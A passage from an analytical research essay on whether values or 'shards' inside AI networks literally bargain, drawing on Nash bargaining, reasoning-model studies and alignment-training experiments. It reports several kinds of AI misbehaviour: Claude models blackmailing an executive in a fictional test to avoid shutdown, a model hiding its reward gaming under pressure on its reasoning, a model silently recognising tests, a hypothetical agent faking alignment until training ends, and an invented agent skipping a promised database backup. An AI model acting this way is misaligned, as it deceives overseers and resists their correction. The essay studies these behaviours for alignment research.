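A single planner could do all these calculations. Turner doubts that even advanced shards have private world models, so the forecasts that the terms depend on would probably come from machinery shared by all the shards. The planner could represent the goals of A and B, work out a division and rewrite the agent to follow it. It would then be hard to identify the parties to the agreement.

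An arbitrator does a similar job for two companies in a dispute, and may well choose the terms they would have negotiated. But the companies exist independently of the arbitrator. They usually agree to arbitration beforehand, argue their own cases, and can protest if the arbitrator misunderstands what they want. A planner that balances two values in its own calculations is more like an arbitrator deciding an imaginary dispute.

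Researchers could test this case too by tampering with the calculation so that the planner represents B as satisfied with 10 units. If B were really a party to the deal, it could still block a 90–10 division.

Shards may have some power to object. When Soares doubted that the AI's final utility function would lead to real diamonds, Turner asked why the diamond-shard wouldn't bid down the plan to adopt it. A strong shard might well succeed. But a bid only influences the decision, so a weak shard could fail and be left with a utility function it had opposed. In a bargain, even a weak party can decline and take its fallback. Turner's argument concerns what the AI's most powerful subshards care about, so the weak shard for human approval might not affect the outcome.

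The handshake also leaves out any shard that is inactive when it takes place. A person's pretzel-shard, for example, is active near pretzels but probably not while the person is thinking about how to reorganise their mind. The planner could take the missing shard's interests into account, as a trustee does for a child, but the shard itself would not have agreed to the deal.

One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to reflection, such as shards for doing science or seeking power, to influence the outcome most. The commenter had an urge to eat ice cream whenever it was in sight, but did not consider eating it a fundamental moral good. On this view, a reflective agent would treat many of its shards as quirks to plan around.

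Another reader argued that shards plan together, so the planner is not a separate authority over them. That may be true, but it makes it harder to identify separate parties to a deal. If the same shards produce every forecast and evaluation, no shard evaluates a deal independently of the others.

### Which values survive reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, doubted that the diamond-shard would prevail. He argued that what shards turn into depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. For example, most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who reflected on this inconsistency might conclude that they should care just as much about people they can't see, or that the people in front of them deserve no more concern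 than they now give people in the abstract.

The strongest value won't necessarily win, either. Soares imagines someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The unease may outlast the enjoyment once the person reflects. Soares found nothing in Turner's story to show that an AI with many shards, only some of them about diamonds, would settle on diamonds.

Turner replied that an AI that decides mainly on the basis of diamonds would reject any utility function it expected to produce fewer of them. Turner considered this a strong argument, other things being equal, but agreed that the question needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of value coalitions. But the argument works equally well for an AI with a single goal, so it gives no reason to think the shards would make a deal.

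Turner responded to the mocking example by arguing that a value's strength is some evidence that it will survive, but that the value also has to be active during reflection and across many situations. If it isn't, and it directly opposes other powerful values, they may plan around it and remove it. Turner expects a different result when values compete only for resources, as a diamond shard and a staple shard would, because both can gain from trade. Turner still considered Soares's concern unresolved.

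Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection to Udell's overview. An AI might make itself more consistent by erasing some of its desires, including any that concern human flourishing, just as people try to get rid of their desires to eat junk food or be cruel. Another reader said that if they could modify themselves, they would probably keep a few goals, such as having a positive impact and becoming very good at something, and discard the rest.

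A participant in the same discussion pointed out that people have a complex balance of values, which would be surprising if one value usually consumed all the others. But people have very little ability to edit their own minds, so their present balance is weak evidence about an agent that can edit its own. The participant accepted that people with more control might end up with only one part of their values, but predicted that they wouldn't.

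Erasure is hard to reconcile with a literal bargain. A party might agree to disappear, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs do, if its successor would pursue enough of what it wanted. A desire for junk food has no such assurance when the agent deletes it. If a handshake preserves the major shards and removes the rest, at most the major shards have bargained.

The designers may also be able to influence the outcome. A commenter on the exchange between Soares and Turner suggested treating reflection as another training context and rewarding the AI when it reflects and concludes that it wants more diamonds. The diamond-shard would then prevail because of the reward, whatever terms it might have negotiated. Byrnes thought this would be difficult. Designers can guess what an AI is thinking about when it is attending to something it can see, and reward it accordingly, but they would probably need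 powerful tools for reading its internal computations to know what they were rewarding when it examines its own preferences.

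## Negotiation between voices in written reasoning

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. This makes bargaining more plausible, because text avoids the limits on what one circuit can pass to another within a forward pass. A sentence can state an offer, a condition or a promise, and every layer can use it at every later step. The reasoning often reads like a conversation in which one voice proposes something and another objects.

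### Conversations in a model's reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with four ordinary instruction-following models that they asked to write out their reasoning.

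Kim and colleagues used another language model to count four conversational behaviours in each text: a question followed by its answer, a shift of viewpoint, a conflict between viewpoints, and a reconciliation of them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. After adjusting for the problem and text length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than that of the most closely related ordinary model, 21 points more likely to contain a shift of viewpoint, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B.

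The judge also divided each text among the "perspectives" it detected. A commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from the published charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per text and the others 1.4. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives. One suggested alternatives, and another objected to adding "deep-seated" because the phrase wasn't in the original.

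Kim and colleagues checked the judge by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the actual number at 0.86, and it matched words to speakers with 82% accuracy when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

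Kim and colleagues then intervened on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into thousands of separate features, they had found a feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" when someone in a conversation is surprised or realises something. They added this feature to the activations at one layer while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

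Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four conversational behaviours more frequent. Subtracting it made all four less frequent but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. The effect was partly specific to this feature, since a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only 4 points more than a random feature of another kind.

Adding the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the experiment can't rule out some unknown process that produces both the conversation and the better reasoning. A habit of writing "Oh!" and checking again might be enough to explain the better reasoning.

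A training experiment gives better evidence that the conversational form itself helps. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and the right format, but not for conversation. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps, and questions and conflicts became more frequent in its reasoning. They also trained models that had first learned from examples of either dialogue or monologue about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue model was right 38% of the time and the monologue model 28%. In a second family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

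Reconciliation, the behaviour most like reaching a settlement, barely increased during the first of these training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the different approaches were competing rather than combining.

### Debate about the right answer

Bargainers can agree on every fact and still want different outcomes. By contrast, two travellers who disagree about whether their train leaves at three or four both want to catch it. They gain nothing by settling on half past three, and a timetable would end the disagreement.

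The voices in the arithmetic puzzles are like the travellers. A voice that gives up a failed attempt to make 32 hasn't made a concession, because it had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Training also rewards the whole text, whichever voice suggested the solution.

The example of the rewritten sentence comes closer to a conflict of aims, since an inventive phrase may be less faithful to the original. But the inventive voice gives up "deep-seated" because it loses the argument, and it gets nothing in return.

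The newsletter Import AI (2026) concluded from the study that models must simulate a world to solve hard problems, "even including representations of other perspectives or other minds". Kim and colleagues were more cautious and took no position on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. In any case, a model could represent several minds to solve a puzzle without giving them opposed goals.

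### Several voices, one writer

Even voices with opposed goals might not correspond to separate parts of the network. The same weights produce every line, much as one novelist writes both sides of a quarrel. The commentary on Kim and colleagues' study lists three possibilities that fit the evidence. The model may repeat patterns of speech that have proved useful, it may contain representations of several reasoners that really exchange ideas, or it may combine hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation.

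Kim and colleagues' steering experiment fits the idea of a single writer rather well. Steering one feature increased both conflict and reconciliation. If it had strengthened one party to a negotiation, we would expect that party to get its way more often, but we would not expect every kind of exchange to increase. Still, the feature might have acted on several internal reasoners at once.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) looked for voices in the activations of four open models. The researchers made a steering vector for each of eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. As the models answered exam questions, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along each vector, and had another model label the role each paragraph expressed.

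The activations matched the labels better than chance in all four models, though only barely in one. They beat a ranking of the roles by frequency in only two. The measurements also helped predict whether the final answer would be correct, but measurements along random directions did about as well. Herrmann and colleagues use "polylogue" only to name the changing measurements, and write that it doesn't imply "discrete agents or voices". The weak match is evidence against identifying each voice with an internal part, although crude vectors, or paragraphs that mix several roles, could also explain it.

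Separate agents may interact differently from voices produced by one writer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single agent that cycled through several personas did worse than a group of agents. The paper attributes the divergence in outputs to exchange between agents, not to the variety of persona labels.

Circuits within one network could still influence each other through the text. A circuit that promotes caution could make the words "back up first" more likely, and a circuit that promotes speed could respond to those words at the next step. But every active circuit can affect every word, so a line written in the voice of caution may partly reflect the speed circuit. Researchers could weaken the caution circuit and check whether the demands in that voice become weaker. If the demands stayed the same with the circuit switched off, the voice would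 be a character in the text that does not represent the circuit.

### A deal between caution and speed

Suppose an AI agent has to delete old accounts from a company's database, and writes this invented piece of reasoning first:

> Caution favors a full backup, but that takes 40 minutes, and speed wants to start deleting now. Caution could settle for backing up just the customer table if speed waits ten minutes for it. Speed will wait if caution drops the final review. Caution agrees, as long as the backup gets made. I'll back up the customer table, delete the old accounts, and skip the review.

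Of the five conditions for bargaining, the text most clearly meets the one about conditional concessions. Caution gives up the full backup only if speed waits, and speed waits only if caution gives up the review. The text also contains expectations about the other side, since caution asks for less after speed objects to the 40 minutes. The network that writes caution's offer can access everything the text says about speed, so neither side can keep a secret. Bargaining is still possible, because Nash also assumed complete knowledge.

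It is less clear that the two sides have preferences. The text describes what each one wants, but a novelist can also write that a character wants money. For the preferences to be more than part of a story, something in the network would have to rank the possible outcomes as the text describes and keep influencing the agent's behaviour according to that ranking.

A voice in the text also has no fallback if the negotiation fails. The network could write that the cautious voice will otherwise refuse the whole task, but that voice can't refuse by itself. The network would have to carry out the refusal, and it could just as easily write that the voice had changed its mind.

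Nothing enforces the commitment, so the agent could write "Agreed" and then skip the backup. Over a longer task, though, caution's voice could bring back the review if it found no backup. That prospect could give speed's voice a reason to keep its promise, as repeated dealings do for people.

Researchers could test whether the concessions are conditional by editing the record of the agent's work. In one version, the agent skips the backup. In another, it tries to make one but the disk fails. Neither version has a backup, so the practical reason to review the deletions is the same. If the agent brought the review back more often after a skipped backup than after a failed one, the broken promise would seem to matter in itself. Even then, the network might be imitating how people in its training data react to broken promises.

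Researchers could also delete the negotiation and leave only the last sentence, which states the plan. If the agent then behaved the same way, the deal would have affected its behavior only as a plan, and the negotiation that led to it would have made no difference.

### Whether written reasoning governs behaviour

A written deal can settle a conflict only if the agent's later behaviour depends on it. The most relevant evidence comes from models deciding whether to grant a request. Their reasoning sometimes alternates between helpfulness and caution. These aims can conflict, because measures that reduce harmful answers often increase needless refusals.

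Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave harmful and harmless requests to four fairly small open models. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision from the network's internal state at the first word of its reasoning. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it granted, the classifier could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time. Predictions based on the first word itself were much less accurate.

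They also looked for places where the text swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and found them in 15% to 34% of the texts. They cut the reasoning off just before and just after each swing, and generated 100 final responses from each version. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings had no significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already went the same way. A compromise between voices at such a point would probably only describe a decision the network had already reached.

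However, the text sometimes affects the decision. Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved it in the direction the text suggested.

Results on other tasks are similar. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning typically reaches a sharp transition, after which further steps don't change the probability of the final answer. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. They call this point a commitment boundary, but it isn't a commitment in the bargaining sense, because the model hasn't promised or threatened anything.

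How much the text contributes also depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Theater*. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the activations revealed the final answer long before the text did. On hard science questions, more of the written reasoning was genuine. The models backtracked almost only in responses where their internal estimate of the answer shifted a lot. A written deal is therefore more likely to affect a difficult decision that the network hasn't already made.

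A deal that affects the decision may still be missing from the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints it had received 95.5% of the time in its reasoning but only 72.5% of the time in its answers.

Training can also weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's use of terms for gaming its reward fell by 61%, but the share of reward gaming that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

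Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, so the model was writing about shortcuts less while apparently taking more of them. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run wasn't part of any production model, but the comparison suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

The same could happen to a deal between caution and speed. If training penalised reasoning that openly puts speed ahead of caution, the network might learn to write a compromise that includes a backup and then skip the backup. Someone who read only the reasoning would think that caution had affected what the network did, and would have to check for the backup to find out otherwise.

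## How talk of bargaining misleads predictions about trained agents

Anyone who takes talk of bargaining between an agent's values literally may predict the wrong behaviour. They would expect a deal to give the weaker value something and its terms to still apply next week, but neither follows if the values only combine their influences.

### What a weak value gets

Udell hopes that human-friendly shards will bargain for a share of an AI system's goal, and thinks even "a small fraction of the blended utility function" would be worth a lot. A commenter asked what would stop the other shards from dominating and extinguishing the human-friendly ones. The reply was that nothing would, "except those shards fighting for their own interests and succeeding to some extent".

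Udell's argument moves from a fraction of a utility function to the same fraction of the future's resources, but these can be very different. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. A strong value, A, has a weight of 0.9, a human-friendly value, B, has a weight of 0.1, and each unit is worth 1 to whichever value gets it. An agent that adds the two maximises

0.9 × A's units + 0.1 × B's units

As with the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A gets all 100 units. B would still get nothing if its weight were 0.49.

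Weighted Nash bargaining is a version of Nash's solution for parties with unequal bargaining power. It maximises

(A's gain)^0.9 × (B's gain)^0.1

If neither A nor B would get anything without a deal, A gets 90 units and B gets 10. Udell hopes for this result, but it depends on what B could withhold by refusing. If A could secure 80 units without B's agreement, they would bargain over only the other 20, and B would get a tenth of those, or 2. If A could take all 100, B would get nothing. Udell expects agentic shards to "completely route around" smaller, non-agentic ones whose ends conflict with theirs. A human-friendly shard that others could route around would have little to withhold, so even literal bargaining might not protect it.

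A sum can also leave B with something if returns diminish, as they do under the logarithmic rule for dividing the future. The result depends on how fast they diminish:

| Worth of *x* units to either value | Worth of one more unit when *x* doubles | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | Unchanged | 100 | 0 |
| √*x* | Falls by 29% | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| log *x* | Falls by half | 90 | 10 |
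| −1/*x* | Falls by three-quarters | 75 | 25 |

In the last three rows, B is sure to get something because the first tiny amount of resources is worth an enormous amount. With a gentler curve, B gets a unit only if A's hundredth unit is worth less than a ninth of B's first. If all first units are worth the same and A's hundredth is worth half as much as its first, A still gets everything. Whether B gets anything therefore depends mostly on A becoming nearly satisfied, which might never happen if A is a value for as many diamonds as possible.

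Most present-day networks draw an action at random from a softmax rather than maximising a sum like this, so a weak influence has some chance of prevailing. If A adds 0.9 to the logit of one of two actions and B adds 0.1 to the logit of the other, the agent takes B's action 31% of the time. If both influences become ten times as strong, B's chance falls to 0.03%, although the ratio between them is still nine to one. B's share isn't a tenth in either case, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more decisive.

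### Punishment and retaliation

Members of a real coalition can punish someone who breaks their agreement, even when doing so also hurts them. Suppose an agent has circuits for health, thrift and work, and each normally adds 1 to the log-odds of staying away from the bar. One Friday the agent's colleagues are going, and the work circuit subtracts 1 instead. If the circuits have a deal, the health circuit might retaliate by no longer supporting early starts on workdays, even though early starts promote health. If their influences only add, the total push to stay away drops from 3 to 1 on Friday, and the health circuit contributes as much as before on Monday.

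Training can resemble punishment, since a negative reward after a bad evening would weaken the work circuit's push. But after an enjoyable evening, training would strengthen that push, whereas a coalition would still have a reason to punish the circuit. Relying on an AI's good values to police one another would therefore be a mistake when defecting is rewarded.

The bargaining metaphor also suggests that a suppressed value will retaliate. Suppose one circuit adds 2 to the logit for eating a biscuit, and another usually subtracts 1.5 from that contribution. If the second circuit is inactive in an unfamiliar setting, the first circuit's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2. This is only a return to its original strength, though an observer might call it retaliation. A retaliating value would add more than 2, or oppose options that the other circuit promotes even when no biscuits were involved.

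The return of a suppressed influence is still a serious concern. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A suppressed value might well persist in the same way, though values differ from knowledge. Designers who expect the value to take revenge might try to placate it instead of looking for situations in which the suppression fails.

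An agent as a whole can make threats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, in fictional scenarios. In one, the model discovers that Kyle, who is about to shut it down, is having an affair. Some Claude models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. This is bargaining between a model and a person, but a reader could easily imagine that a slighted value for survival inside the model was behind the threat.

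Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail without any such value. Nearly all of the model's earlier safety training had consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. In the blackmail scenario it had tools, and they think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it had learned from. The model's threat was conditional, but that is no evidence that parts of the network make conditional deals with each other.

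### Compromises in new situations

Suppose that in the situations an agent was trained on, its honesty circuit adds 2 to the logit of an honest response and its kindness circuit adds 2 to the logit of a kind one. The agent gives each response half the time, which looks like a settled compromise. In a new situation, the honesty circuit adds only 0.5 and the kindness circuit adds 3, so the agent gives the kind response 92% of the time. No agreement has been broken, because the even split came from the two circuits adding equal amounts.

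Udell describes shards agreeing on a common moral rule, but calls what the rule does outside the shards' own contexts "undetermined and unimportant". People who have settled a dispute often have a reason to extend the settlement to similar cases, since either can object if the other doesn't. So expecting a shard compromise to last relies more on the everyday meaning of "compromise" than on shard theory.

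An experiment with language models shows how unreliable that expectation can be. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took models that had finished general training on text, trained them on artificial documents about how they were supposed to behave, and then gave them alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. Someone who saw only the alignment training and thought of its result as a settlement would make the same prediction for both models and be wrong about at least one.

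Researchers can also measure whether a balance between values holds across contexts. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations and reduces the values Claude expresses to four scales, each running between two groups of values, such as those related to emotional warmth and those related to rigour. If warmth and rigour had a general agreement, Claude's position between them should be much the same in every language, whereas it could shift if each is an influence with its own triggers. A shift would not settle the question, though, because people may ask about different things in different languages.

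### Where "only sums" misleads

The parts of a network can add their influences without each making a fixed contribution. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a language model as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, which depends on the context, and adds the result to the network's running total. A contribution measured in one context may therefore be far larger or smaller in another, which someone who rejects the talk of bargaining might overlook.

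Researchers at Anthropic describe a case in which two influences seem to work only together. A model asked to play a preschool child declined to answer a hard mathematical question, partly because of a feature that represents that a problem can't easily be solved. The same feature was active when the model played a graduate student and didn't decline, so difficulty alone wasn't enough. The preschool role alone wasn't enough either, since the model would still give the square root of 25 when playing the child.

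This may be gating, but influences that only add can also appear to interact when researchers measure them in percentages. To tell which it is, researchers would have to check whether the role changes how much difficulty adds to the log-odds.

Agents that model their own situation are harder to predict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. An accurate reconstruction means the description preserved much of the information. Using this method, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

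Suppose a caution circuit adds 3 to the log-odds of a safe action when the model classifies its situation as a test and 1 otherwise, while other influences always subtract 2. The model then acts safely 73% of the time in situations it classifies as tests and 27% of the time in others. The influences still add, but researchers who fitted the sum to test results without including this classification would overestimate how often the model acts safely in ordinary use.

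An agent that can predict its own training might foresee that training will weaken one of its values whenever that value affects its behaviour, and so behave as its trainers want until training ends. Anyone who only added up the visible influences on its behaviour would wrongly conclude that the value was weak. Anthropic reported evidence in 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states, which is some reason to take this kind of self-knowledge seriously. The agent could carry out this plan without any agreement among its values.

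### What recent alignment training suggests

Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training would stop Claude from misbehaving in situations unlike those it was trained on. They mainly measured how often a model gave in to temptation in three fictional tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

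Training on new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the misbehaviour rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much text brought it down to about 1%. But these examples were still near-copies of the tests, and training of that kind did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

Another set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI had no tools and no decision of its own to make, yet the training carried over to tests in which it had both. The resulting model also did better in the broader audit than the models trained on near-copies. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should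 behave.

Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when Kutasov and colleagues combined them with stories about AIs behaving well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

But seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their near-copies also generalised poorly. Training on specific failures can generalise more broadly, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including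 deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on.

Neither picture of how values interact explains these results well. If values bargain, the advice may have given an ethical value better terms everywhere, while the near-copies won it a concession in one place. If influences combine, the advice may have strengthened a circuit with broad triggers, and the near-copies one with narrow triggers. Both explanations come after the fact. Someone who assumed that influences spread to whatever looks most similar would have predicted that the near-copies would work best.

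The direction of the side effects is slightly more informative. In the kitchen and hall example, if training makes the agent always follow the fitness value in the kitchen, a bargain would make it follow the biscuit value in the hall as compensation. Combined influences would more likely make the agent favour fitness in the hall too, or have no effect there. Kutasov and colleagues found that better behaviour in one setting came with better or unchanged behaviour elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues also found improvements elsewhere. These results don't look like compensation, but neither experiment involved two values with something to trade, so they are only weak evidence against bargaining.

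Another result from Kutasov and colleagues is weak evidence against a settled compromise. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. It's hard to see why an agreement between values would lapse because of a name, whereas a name could easily be one of the triggers for an influence. Kutasov and colleagues prefer a third explanation that doesn't require shards, in which the model plays a character and behaves worse when it detaches from the one its safety training shaped.

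### Suggestive names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the general mistake in the 1970s. AI programmers liked to give parts of their programs names such as "understand" or "goal". McDermott objected that calling a program's main loop "understand" begs the question. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. A programmer who chose a name that describes what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would have to argue that finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding.

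Turner has applied this warning to writing about AI alignment, listing "agent", "reward", "goal" and "optimization pressure" among the suspect terms. "Reward", for instance, suggests something the network wants, an idea Turner had already argued against in 2022. The warning applies equally to shard theory's "bids" and Turner's "values handshake", though neither is on the list.

Applying McDermott's exercise to Udell's hope turns "The human-friendly shards will bargain for a tenth of the future" into "G1 supplies a tenth of the total that G2 and G1 add up to". The second sentence gives no reason to expect that G1 will get a tenth of anything. That conclusion would also require that G1 can block the outcome and that G2 would lose if it did, and these are the claims that need evidence.

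Several readers thought Turner's criticism of the terms was too harsh. One said that "expectation" to them just means a probability-weighted average, and that critics should attack faulty arguments rather than vocabulary. If a term has misled someone, this reader argued, critics should be able to unpack it and show where. Another recommended working through the argument with a typical example in mind, because long, precise substitutes for familiar words take up too much working memory. A third worried that precise substitutes can make people feel they understand something when they don't.

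These are reasonable objections, and "bid" does little harm to a reader who remembers Pope and Turner's thin definition. Such words mislead when a conclusion relies on their ordinary meaning, for example when someone expects the loser of an auction to keep its money or a party to a treaty to get its share.

Language models also complicate McDermott's point. Renaming a loop in an ordinary program doesn't change what the program does, but a language model learns from text, including text about itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Kutasov and colleagues' stories suggest that such descriptions can change behaviour. So if a model's training text often described its values as negotiating, the model might well write out more negotiations. The description would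 then be more accurate about what the model writes, but not necessarily about how its circuits work.

### When the language of agents is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking this way. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. In his standard example, a good player can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and can see the obvious threats, though nobody could do so by tracing the currents in its circuits. For Dennett, this success justifies the language, without anyone having to find a separate wish to win in the machine. Treating a thermostat as an agent helps much less, because we can already predict what it will do from its setting and the room's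 temperature.

The stance clearly works for some whole AI systems. For example, someone who assumed that Claude wanted to avoid shutdown could have predicted the blackmail. But this success doesn't justify using the same language for a system's parts, just as a company's negotiating a merger doesn't mean that its accounts department is negotiating with its lawyers.

To be justified, talk of bargaining between the parts of a network would have to predict better than rival accounts do. One defender of shard theory argued that the theory makes risky predictions. In experiments where people obey cruel orders, the orders come from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and it would count against shard theory if people became just as deferential around chihuahuas. This is a real prediction, but it comes from the claim that past reinforcement ties shards to particular contexts, so it would be the same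 if shards only added their influences.

A fair test would compare a bargaining model with a model made of sums and gates that has the same number of adjustable parameters, because with enough parameters either could fit any record of past behaviour. Researchers would fit both models to an agent's ordinary choices and record each model's predictions before intervening. They could then raise one value's fallback, remove a concession or put the agent in a new context. If the bargaining model predicted the results consistently better, Dennett's argument would justify using it, even if nobody had yet found the bargaining parties in the weights. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction, and bargaining might be a useful description at one of them.

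The bargaining model might also make the better predictions in many rounds when the network only computes Nash's formula. Researchers would therefore need to add a round where they alter the calculation to give one of the values less than the formula would, and see whether that value blocks the result.
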